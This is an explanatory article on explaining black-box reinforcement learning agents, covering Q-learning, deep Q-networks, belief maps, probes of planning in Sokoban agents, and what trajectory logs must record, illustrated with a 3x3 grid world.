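# Explaining black-box reinforcement learning agents in sequential decision tasks

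## Q-learning, deep Q-networks and the questions asked of them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. The agent isn't shown the right move. It receives only a numerical reward after each step, which may be zero for long stretches, so it has to find out which early moves led to a reward much later. Two standard ways to train such an agent are Q-learning, which dates from 1989, and the deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. Either can produce an agent that acts well but gives no reasons for its actions. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) try to supply those reasons, often by treating the trained agent as a black box and working only from its behaviour.

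### States, rewards and returns

At every step, the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The task is a *Markov decision process* if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of every state, action and reward from running the policy until the episode ends.

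The agent learns to make its *return* large. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, does the shrinking:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

A grid world is about the smallest task in which all of this appears. *Recursive Backwards Q-Learning in Deterministic Environments* (Diekhoff and Fischer, 2024) describes the usual form: each tile is a state, the agent can move up, down, left or right, a move off the edge leaves it where it is, and a pit is a tile that ends the episode in failure.

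In a simple example, an agent moves on a 3×3 grid, with cells written as (row, column). It starts at (1,1). Reaching the goal at (3,3) gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. The centre, (2,2), is a pit that gives −1 and also ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and bumping into an edge leaves the agent in place. The discount factor is 0.9.

Six four-move routes lead from start to goal, but four of them cross the unsafe centre. The other two are the top route (right, right, down, down) and the left route (down, down, right, right). Both give the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. Only the discount makes reaching the goal sooner better in this grid. With γ = 1, an agent that bumped into a wall fifty times before walking to the goal would get the same return as one that went directly.

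### The Q-learning update

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and then acting greedily, which means always taking the action with the highest Q-value. In the simplest version, the agent keeps these estimates in a table with one row for each state and one column for each action. In his 1989 PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Christopher Watkins proposed a way to fill in the table. According to Royal Holloway, University of London, the first rigorous proof that the method converges came in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992).

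After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is the highest Q-value among all actions a′ available in the new state s′. The *target*, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of acting greedily from s′ onward. The term in square brackets is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that gap the agent closes. At α = 0 the agent ignores the new experience, and at α = 1 it replaces the old estimate with the target. If the move ended the episode, the target is the reward alone, because there is no next state to value.

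Suppose all Q-values in the 3×3 grid start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent happens to walk the top route. Its first three moves earn nothing and lead to cells whose Q-values are all 0, so the table does not change. The last move, down from (2,3), earns +1, and its Q-value becomes

0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

The agent walks the same route again. This time the move before last, down from (1,3), leads to a cell where one action has a value:

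0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

The value of the last move then rises by half of its remaining gap, to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The two earlier moves are still at 0. Value spreads back from the goal by one cell per episode, and the first move out of the start gets a value above zero only in the fourth episode, when it reaches about 0.046. Diekhoff and Fischer show the same effect in a one-dimensional grid with a penalty of −1 for each ordinary step and a reward of 10 at the end. Their agent takes the best action at every step and still needs six episodes before its table yields an optimal policy. Some estimates along the correct path get worse before they improve, because the step penalties affect them before the reward does.

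With enough varied experience the 3×3 table settles. The value of a state is the highest Q-value in its row, and the settled values are these:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.729 (start) | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| **Row 2** | 0.81 | pit | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0.9 | 1 | goal |

Each cell is worth 0.9 times as much as its best neighbour, except the two cells next to the goal, which are worth the full reward of 1.

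At (1,2), moving right has a Q-value of 0.81. Moving up bumps the edge and wastes a step, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Moving left, back to the start, has a value of 0.656, and moving down into the pit has a value of −1. Q-learning is *model-free*, which means that the agent never builds a map. Its table doesn't record that the centre is a pit, only a value of −1 for each of the four moves that lead there. At the start, moving right and moving down both have a value of exactly 0.729. A trained agent must break that tie, perhaps by taking whichever action comes first in its list, and from then on it will go the same way every time.

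Q-learning needs enough varied experience to learn the optimal values. After two episodes along the top route, every entry for (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2), the cells between start and goal on the left route, is still 0, and two hundred such episodes would not change that. Watkins and Dayan prove that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A fixed rate of 0.5 violates the last condition, but this does no harm in the 3×3 grid, where moves and rewards are deterministic, so there is no noise to average out.

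To try a variety of actions, agents commonly follow an *ε-greedy* rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action otherwise. The Q-learning update always uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one, so the agent learns about the greedy policy while following a more random one. Its training record can therefore look quite different from its behaviour once exploration is switched off.

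### From a table to a network

The 3×3 grid has seven cells in which the agent acts and four actions, so its table has 28 entries. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents to play Atari video games from screen images, which they reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. A single image does not show which way things are moving, so they stacked the last four frames, giving the agent an input of 28,224 numbers. No table could have a row for every combination of these numbers. Even if one could, the agent would almost never meet the same row twice, and updating one row would not change the values in similar rows.

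A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. To train it, the agent computes the same target as before and adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error,

( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a; θ) )².

Mnih and colleagues trained agents to play seven games, using the same architecture for each and no knowledge of the individual games. The agents beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

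Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when a network replaces the table. The proof by Watkins and Dayan assumes a look-up table, and they note that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. Updating a table changes one entry, whereas updating a network's weights can change the Q-values of many states, including states the agent has not visited recently. DQN relies on two techniques to keep training from diverging.

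*Experience replay* stores each step as a tuple of state, action, reward and next state in a large memory, and trains the network on random samples from that memory. Random sampling avoids training on runs of consecutive steps, which closely resemble one another. Storing the steps also lets the agent learn from each one many times. Mnih and colleagues add that replay counters a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If the current best action is to move left, new data come mostly from the left-hand side. If the best action then switches to the right, so do the data, and the weights may oscillate or diverge. Sampling from a long memory reduces this risk because the data are averaged over many past versions of the policy.

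The other device is the *target network*. The target includes the network's own Q-values for the next state, so every change to the weights also changes the target. DQN agents from 2015 onwards therefore keep a second copy of the network, use it to compute the targets, and update it only at intervals. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes this as slowing down the moving target.

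Several extensions to DQN soon followed. Double DQN corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values, duelling networks estimate the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and prioritised replay samples some stored experiences more often than others. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six such extensions in one agent and achieved the best results of its time on the Atari benchmark. This variety matters for explanation because the agents differ internally. For example, one of the extensions has the network predict a whole distribution of returns, where DQN predicts a single number. An explanation method that needs only the agent's actions works unchanged on all these designs.

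### Explaining a finished agent

A researcher has *black-box access* to an agent when they can watch its actions, or place it in a chosen state and see which action it picks, but cannot see its weights, Q-values or training. Suppose the agent from the 3×3 grid has converged and breaks the tie at the start by moving right. Someone who watches a thousand episodes will see right, right, down, down every time, and may well conclude that the agent rates the top route above the left one. The agent values both routes equally, at 0.729, but an observer would need to see its Q-table to know this.

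*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the common vocabulary. A *local* explanation accounts for one choice of action, such as the move right at (1,2). A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the agent keeps to the edge cells and takes the shortest way round to the goal. A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training, without changing the policy. An *intrinsic* explanation requires a policy designed to be readable, such as a short list of if-then rules that the agent learned in place of a network. Whether a small Q-table counts as readable is disputed. *Model-specific* methods work only for one type of policy, while *model-agnostic* methods treat the agent as a black box and rely on its observed behaviour or on a *surrogate*, a readable model fitted to imitate the agent.

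An explanation also depends on the alternative the person asking has in mind. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that people usually ask why P happened rather than some Q, even when they leave Q unspoken, and that a different Q calls for a different answer. For example, the agent at (1,2) moves right rather than down because down leads into the pit. It moves right rather than up because up wastes a step, which reduces the discounted return by 0.081.

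### What the questions are about

Surveys of the field sort its methods in different ways, and Saulières says there is no consensus. Rachum and colleagues pooled the papers from three surveys and sorted them by *explanation target*, which is what a method is meant to explain. Their counts appear below, each with an example question about the 3×3 grid.

| Target | A question about the 3×3 grid | Papers |
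|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent move right at (1,2)? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which moves in this episode decided its outcome? | 11 |
| Policy | How does the agent choose its moves in general? | 192 |
| Objective (goal) | What reward would account for these moves? | 3 |
| Learning process | Why did it settle on the top route and not the left one? | 17 |

Of the 328 entries, 297 concern policies or single actions. Goals have received almost no attention, though a person deciding whether to trust an agent might well ask about its goal first. Someone with only black-box access cannot answer the question about learning, because the answer depends on the tie-breaking rule and the training episodes.

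Rachum and colleagues drew up the table to show a gap in it. People who deploy agents often worry about a habit, something the agent tends to do in certain situations across many episodes. One of the paper's examples is a music recommender that works well except that it answers one query in ten with *The Final Countdown*. No single choice of the song is wrong, so a method that explains single actions misses the habit. An explanation of the whole policy makes the habit hard to find among everything else the system does.

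They propose to make *behaviour* a target in its own right by defining a behaviour measure, which is any function m that takes a policy and returns a higher number the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. In the 3×3 grid, m could be the average probability of stepping into the pit from the four cells beside it. For the greedy agent, m is 0. For an agent that still takes a uniformly random action one time in five, m is 0.05, because a quarter of those random actions lead into the pit.

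The definition is broad, and the paper tests no explanation method on it. It analyses three existing methods and argues that each could take m as its target. Black-box access is enough to estimate how strong a habit is, but two of the three methods need the agent's weights. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to choose which states to average over. A policy may act arbitrarily in states it never visits, and a measure that includes those states will reflect that arbitrary behaviour.

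Saulières's survey, which has a 2024 cut-off, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how they do it. Some papers appear in more than one group. Of those that explain a policy, 88 put the policy itself into a readable form, 49 make the task description readable (its states, rewards or transitions), 29 summarise the policy through selected examples, and 10 offer visual tools. Only 13 papers explain a trajectory. For single actions, 54 papers identify the features of the state that mattered to the choice, and 31 identify the outcome the agent could expect from it.

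Much of this work does not apply to an existing black-box agent. Of the 88 papers on readable policies, 54 train a readable policy from the outset, and the other 34 fit a surrogate. Saulières counts 32 papers on *saliency maps*, which are heat maps laid over an image to mark the pixels that mattered to a decision. In 22 of these, the map comes from gradients or attention modules inside the network, so the method requires access to the network. The other 10 alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the agent's output. This is closer to black-box access, but many of them measure the effect on Q-values or other value estimates, which an outside observer would not have.

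It is also hard to tell which methods work best, because only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within XRL compare their explanations with those of another XRL method.

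## Why a trained Q-learner is treated as a black box

Researchers call a trained Q-learner a black box for at least four reasons, and addressing one may not address the others. The agent's owner may keep its policy private. The policy may be a network too complex to read. It may be a table with readable entries, but too many for anyone to go through. Even a short table contains only Q-values, each of which summarizes a whole series of future events in one number.

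*Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024) distinguishes privacy from complexity as reasons a policy can be a black box. If a company publishes the weights of its DQN, the policy is no longer private but is no easier to understand. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, that it is impossible to understand a neural network policy or prove properties of it.

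The size of the Q-table is a separate obstacle. The 3×3 grid needs 28 Q-values. A 100×100 grid needs about 40,000, and adding ten doors that can each be open or shut multiplies that by 1,024, to about 41 million. Each entry is as easy to read as in the small grid, but a person would have to summarise the table to learn much from it, and the summary could misdescribe the policy.

A Q-value compresses information about future rewards into one number, whatever the size of the table. A Q-value of 0.729 may mean that the agent is on course for a reward of 1 on its fourth move, as at the start of the 3×3 grid. In another task, the same number could mean a 72.9% chance of a reward of 1 on the next move and no reward after that.

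### Does a small Q-table explain itself?

Deproost and colleagues list tabular Q-learning among the methods that are interpretable by design. They write that when there are few states and actions, a user can understand why the agent prefers an action "simply by looking at the table".

This is partly right for the 3×3 grid. Anyone who reads the row for (1,2) can predict the next move and see how much worse each alternative is. That may be all a programmer needs to check the code. But only a reader who also has the map can tell that the −1 for moving down stands for a pit, and most of the explanation then comes from the map.

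*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection using the example of a robot that learned to take another route after receiving penalties near some stairs. The robot's Q-values are lower along the stairs, but they contain no reference to stairs. If asked why the robot took the longer route, its designers could say from the policy only that the shorter route had a lower expected return.

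The timing of rewards disappears too. In an example by Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, a drone in a grid can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, up has a Q-value of 3.26 and down has a Q-value of 3.52. The two numbers look alike, but the expected rewards behind them, after discounting, do not:

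| Move | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Adding up a row gives the Q-value, but nobody can get back from the Q-value to the row.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested Q-values with 81 participants, who saw an agent that had to reach a green square while avoiding a dangerous object. Participants weren't told which object was dangerous. They predicted whether the agent would go up or down, and the researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong. One group then saw the average Q-value along each path, for example 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down. Another group saw an explanation that named the source of the reward or penalty, such as the blue obstacles.

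In the next two rounds, 14 of the 21 people who saw Q-values predicted both moves correctly, compared with 18 of the 21 who saw the named sources and 11 of the 20 who saw only the right answer. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that Q-values are worse for prediction. Participants found Q-values significantly harder to understand, rating them 3.28 out of 5, compared with 4.38 for the named sources. This is only indirect evidence about tables of Q-values, because each participant saw two averages and never a row of Q-values.

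So the disagreement is largely about which question an explanation should answer. A reader can see from a small Q-table which action has the highest value and by how much, but needs other information to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Two routes with the same values

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an action by its *intended outcome*, the future states and actions that the agent has learned to expect after it. "Intended" and "expect" refer here to estimates that the agent forms in training and don't imply that it has a mind. They proved that in tasks with more than one optimal policy, no general method can recover the intended outcome from the finished Q-values.

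The proof uses a small chain of states in which two routes lead to the same reward. Two agents that have learned to expect different routes can have exactly the same Q-values. A procedure that receives only the Q-values must therefore give the same explanation for both agents, and that explanation is wrong for at least one of them.

The start of the 3×3 grid is such a fork, since right and down are both worth 0.729. Two trained agents may choose differently there even though all 28 entries in their tables agree. The ambiguity also affects moves that lead back to the fork. Moving up from the start hits the edge and wastes a step, so its value is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. That value is the same whether the agent, while learning it, assumed it would next take the top route, the left route, or sometimes one and sometimes the other.

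Ties like this are common in grid worlds. An empty 5×5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, all with the same return. Yau and colleagues also found a tie in Taxi, a standard test task in which a cab fetches a passenger on a small grid. A DQN rarely has two exactly equal Q-values, because approximation errors make them differ slightly. Those errors then determine which route the agent takes, but they explain its choice little better than an exact tie would.

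One of the paper's reviewers at the NeurIPS conference pointed out that the theorem's proof gives a single counterexample. That is enough to rule out a general method for recovery from Q-values, but it doesn't show that recovery fails in every task with several optimal policies. The proof also doesn't address tasks with only one optimal policy.

### Tracing the route

Suppose someone has the full, settled table for the 3×3 grid, knows where each move leads, and knows that the agent prefers right to down in a tie. They can look up the best action at the start, work out the next cell, and repeat. The only possible path is right, right, down, down. If moves had random effects, they could run the policy many times and count where the agent went. The same reviewer asked what the method of Yau and colleagues adds to such a simulation, which the reviewer called "a pretty easy thing to do".

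The agent's Q-values can help explain behavior that a simulation only shows, when the environment differs from the one in which the agent learned. Suppose someone builds a wall between (1,2) and (1,3) after training, when the agent no longer learns. The agent moves right from its starting cell to (1,2) and then pushes against the wall forever, because right still has the highest Q-value there. A simulation would show that the agent is stuck and never earns anything, but not that it keeps pushing because its estimates still lead through the wall to the goal.

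In their reply, Yau and colleagues gave an example of such a mismatch. The reviewer liked it but called it engineered and wanted evidence that the problem arises in realistic tasks. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) agreed, calling the mismatch a major assumption that the paper should have stated at the outset. This seems fair, because in an unchanged task, with a well-trained agent and a known rule for ties, simulation gives nearly all the information that the intended outcome would.

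*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related distinction between explaining an outcome, a measurable consequence of the agent's actions, and explaining a prediction, an estimate of that outcome. Someone working from the agent's behaviour can study outcomes directly, but the agent's predictions are harder to access.

Much of what a Q-value hides can still be recovered afterwards from fresh experience. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, take a finished black-box policy and learn what to expect at each later step after a given action. If O_h(s, a) is the expected reward h steps after taking action a in state s, then

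Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γ O₁(s, a) + γ² O₂(s, a) + …

Moving right at the start of the 3×3 grid gives the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1. Moving up gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the reward comes one step later. The outcome can also be an event, such as entering the pit, in which case O_h is the probability of that event at step h.

Ruggeri and colleagues prefer this to running simulations in a learned model of the environment, where small errors build up from step to step. They also criticise an earlier method for showing only the most likely future, which would leave out most of the possible futures in a random environment. The theorem doesn't rule out their approach, which uses new transitions as well as the policy. But the estimates describe the environment in which those transitions were recorded. With the wall in place, the learned rewards for moving right would all be 0, and the agent's mistaken expectation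 would again be hidden.

Towers and colleagues change the agent instead. Their modified DQN outputs the next N expected rewards separately, plus one number for all later rewards, and chooses actions by the sum. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this form, and the new agents scored close to the originals. The explanations then come from the network that makes the decisions, but its predictions may differ from the original agent's.

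### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues concluded that the agent should collect the missing information while it learns. Next to each Q-value it keeps a *belief map*, H(s, a), which records the future states and actions it expects after taking action a in state s, with later ones counting for less. The map has one entry for every state–action pair in the task. After each step, the agent updates it in the same way as the Q-value:

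H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 in the entry for the step just taken and 0 everywhere else. The action a\* is the greedy action in the next state s′, which the Q-learning update also used. If the step ended the episode, the agent leaves out the next-state term.

In the 3×3 grid, the settled map for moving right at the start has four entries above zero: 1 for right at (1,1), 0.9 for right at (1,2), 0.81 for down at (1,3) and 0.729 for down at (2,3). The map for moving down at the start has the same four numbers along the left route. The two actions have equal Q-values but different maps, so the maps keep information about the route that the Q-values lose.

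A belief map also has to agree with the Q-value it explains. Let R be the reward map, which lists the reward for each action in each state. In the grid, R is 1 for the two moves into the goal, −1 for the four moves into the pit and 0 for the rest. Multiplying H(s, a) by R entry by entry, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b), summed over all states x and actions b.

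For moving right at the start, only the move into the goal contributes, giving 0.729 × 1 = 0.729.

The proof goes one update at a time. The equation holds at the beginning if all the maps and Q-values start at 0. If it holds before an update, multiplying each term of the belief update by R turns 1(s, a) into the reward r and H(s′, a\*) into the Q-value of the best next action. The result is the Q-learning update, so the equation still holds afterwards. This requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. If the reward is partly random, the two sides agree on average but not at every update.

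Because the equation holds throughout training, a map can show how far learning has progressed. After the two episodes along the top route with a learning rate of 0.5, moving down from (1,3) has a Q-value of 0.225. The belief map for that move contains 0.75 for the move and 0.225 for the next one, down from (2,3) into the goal. Tracing the greedy route from (1,3) would give 1 and 0.9, because the agent will make both moves. The map's numbers are lower because the agent has so far learned little about what follows.

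The maps take a lot of memory. Each of the 28 Q-values in the small grid needs a map with 28 entries, or 784 numbers in all. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so its 3,000 Q-values would need 9 million numbers. A reviewer noted that the tabular method suits only tasks with few states and actions, and Towers and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown that it scales to complex environments.

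A second neural network can replace the table of maps, but the proof then fails. The proof relies on table updates, which move one entry by an exact fraction of the gap. The belief network and the Q-network have different weights and make different errors, so their outputs may not satisfy the equation. A DQN's belief map is therefore an approximation and could be wrong about the Q-value it is meant to explain. A reviewer remarked that the DQN's maps looked fuzzier in cart-pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and asked whether they showed anything beyond an agent doing something reasonable.

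Yau and colleagues also applied belief maps to blackjack, where one action can lead to many states. Suppose the player has 16, with no ace counting as 11, and takes another card. Five of the thirteen ranks bring the total to between 17 and 21, and the other eight make the player go bust. If the player stops at 17 or more, an accurate map (before discounting) has 1/13 at each of those five totals, and the missing 8/13 is the chance of going bust. The map for stopping at 16 contains only that step. Against a dealer's ten, the two choices have almost the same expected return, so the Q-values alone would barely distinguish them.

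One reviewer was puzzled that the dealer's card stays fixed in these maps, but this is because the dealer draws only after the player has stopped. Another reviewer had the more basic worry that there was no way to check whether the maps reflect what drives the agent, and suggested using a map to change the agent's behaviour.

### Ignoring the network, or reading it

An explanation method that needs only an agent's actions works on a Q-table, a DQN or a hand-written program, and the owner doesn't have to release any weights. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* argues that observation is the only way to infer what an agent is trying to do when its internals are inaccessible or unintelligible. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this is feasible in general, and several goals can fit the same behaviour.

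The main drawback is that different mechanisms can produce the same actions. A script that only outputs "right, right, down, down" matches the Q-learner in every episode of the 3×3 grid, though it has no values and no estimate of future outcomes. Researchers have looked inside the network to find out which mechanism an agent uses.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) made an early attempt to interpret a DQN in *Graying the black box*. They recorded the 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer for each of 120,000 states of an Atari game. They then plotted the states so that those with similar activations lay close together, and coloured the points by features such as the player's position or the number of lives. The clusters often matched recognisable phases of play, and Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an internal model of the game without being trained to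 do so. But a person had to choose the features and interpret the clusters, and the clusters don't show that the network uses the distinctions between them when it acts.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built a DQN that was easier to inspect. In Ms. Pac-Man, their agent seemed to have memorised player positions from training, and tests on unfamiliar examples showed that it could easily overfit to its training trajectories. Someone who watched the agent only in familiar situations would have had no reason to suspect this.

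The strongest case for looking inside an agent comes from Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a DRC agent, whose network has memory but no built-in model of the environment. The agent isn't a Q-learner, since it outputs its choice of action directly. DRC agents were already known to solve more levels when they had extra time before moving, which looked like planning. But complicated rules of thumb could have produced the same behaviour, so watching the agent could not show whether it was planning.

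Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square of the 8×8 board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own movements. The researchers took the correct answers from what the agent went on to do in 3,000 recorded episodes. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

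The predictions, combined across the whole board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when one turned out to be blocked. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

They then changed the agent's plan to test whether its behaviour would change too. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. Doing this at the network's third layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is close to the test that the NeurIPS reviewer had wanted for belief maps.

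The theorem of Yau and colleagues shows that Q-values may not determine what an agent expects, but a network contains much more than its outputs. Bush and colleagues recovered a trained agent's expected future moves without any record from its training, but they needed its activations, which black-box access does not provide.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to describe much of the mechanism in another DRC agent. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network's weights extend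 a route square by square. If part of the route leads to a dead end, negative numbers at the walls spread back along it and remove that part.

So the agent had learned part of a model of how moves change the board, though its training method was model-free. Deproost and colleagues are too pessimistic about understanding networks, at least for this agent. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their understanding of the network to improve the agent. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent, trained only on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level.

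How far this extends to other agents is uncertain. The DRC network keeps the layout of the board in its memory, so researchers know where to look for a plan about a given square. Even so, Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the agent might use before they could probe for them, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and still could not interpret 21. Finding information in a network is also weaker evidence that the agent uses it than changing the information and watching the agent respond. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines this gap in agents built on language models. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

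## What an explanation method needs from the agent's trajectories

Without access to an agent's activations, a researcher can explain its behavior only as far as records of that behavior allow. No method can recover a reward that nobody recorded, or show how the agent behaves in a cell it never entered.

### What to record

A record usually covers one step and has five fields: the state, the action, the next state, the reward, and whether the episode ended. One episode in the 3×3 grid, with an agent that goes right at the start, gives four records:

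| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | right | (1,2) | 0 | no |
| (1,2) | right | (1,3) | 0 | no |
| (1,3) | down | (2,3) | 0 | no |
| (2,3) | down | (3,3) | 1 | yes |

The state and action are enough to train an imitation of the agent, or to count how often it does something. The next state shows where the action led. A log can leave it out if the records stay in order, because the following record begins with it. With the rewards, a researcher can calculate the return from each step onward without using the Q-table. Working backwards from the last record gives 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, the same values the settled Q-table has for these four cells.

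The end marker shows where to stop adding rewards. Without it, the agent seems to jump from the goal back to (1,1), and rewards from the next episode are counted in this episode's return. It also helps to record why an episode ended. If it hit a time limit, the task would have continued, so the recorded rewards may add up to only part of the return.

Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, point out that earlier decision-tree explanations of agents used only the states and actions and ignored their order. Such a tree can predict the next action, but it can't show how well the agent is doing or where it will go next. Their tree groups states by the agent's action, the return that followed, and how the state changed by the next step. They also use the order of the records to estimate how often the agent moves from one group to another.

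The test used a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end, and 10,000 records per agent. Once it had enough branches, a tree that gave equal weight to actions, changes of state and returns predicted the first two almost as well as trees built to predict only one of the three. It was noticeably worse at predicting returns.

A logged return can also differ from the agent's own estimate. In the example of the wall built after training, the logged returns fall to 0 but the Q-values stay the same.

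### Levels of access

Some methods need only a log of states and actions, such as *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) for agents that play video games. Others query the agent. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries a policy for its action in states the method selects. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) connects the agent to a simulator, sets the starting state and gives the agent a plan to carry out. The table orders the kinds of access roughly from least to most.

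| Access | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logged state–action pairs | What the agent did in the states it reached | Ragodos and colleagues compare new game frames with logged ones |
| Logs with transitions and rewards | What happened next, and the return | Bewley and Lawry group states by action, return and change of state |
| Queries in any state | What the agent would do in states it has not reached | Elashkin and Grumberg look for the smallest change of state that alters the action |
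| A simulator that can be reset | What follows from another start or another action | Verma and colleagues test what each action requires and does |
| Q-values | How the agent rates the actions it did not take | Deproost and colleagues describe reading a small Q-table directly |
| Training history | What the agent experienced while learning | Yau and colleagues build belief maps during training |

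Black-box access does not include Q-values or training history, but many methods described as black-box use them, perhaps because the term often means only that the method does not access the network's weights. For example, the scores used to identify important moments in an episode often come from Q-values. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) starts from the premise that a trained policy is a black box, but its method uses the policy's highest-probability action, and its exact results also require the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. Someone who could only watch the agent would have to estimate all of these.

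Training history is also easy to lose. *D'BEAST* explains self-driving agents through logged bad experiences, which works only if somebody kept the log.

The levels don't always build on one another. An owner may let outsiders query a policy without giving them a simulator, or a simulator may be public while the policy is private. Simulators also differ in where they can restart. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a *global simulator*, which can start from any state and action, from a *local simulator*, which can return only to states it has already visited. With a local simulator, a researcher who wants to see what the grid agent does at (2,1) must first force it to move down from the start, then hand back control.

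An exact reset requires more than the screen image. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that branches off from saved states, stores the Atari emulator's state along with its random-number generator and step counters. If part of the state is hidden, the researcher has to guess it from past observations. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) shows that a guess can produce the correct next observation but wrong ones later.

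### Coverage and occupancy

*Coverage* is the share of possible states that the data include. The greedy agent in the 3×3 grid visits four of the seven cells in which it can act, so its coverage is 57%. It tries only four of the 28 combinations of cell and action. Recording more episodes would add no new cells or combinations, because every episode would be the same.

Coverage counts a state once, however often the agent visits it. *Discounted occupancy* measures how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less:

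d(s) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after one step, and the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. For the greedy agent, with γ = 0.9, the four cells on the top route have occupancies of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.073. The goal has the remaining 0.656 if we treat it as a state the agent never leaves. The three cells on the left route have an occupancy of 0.

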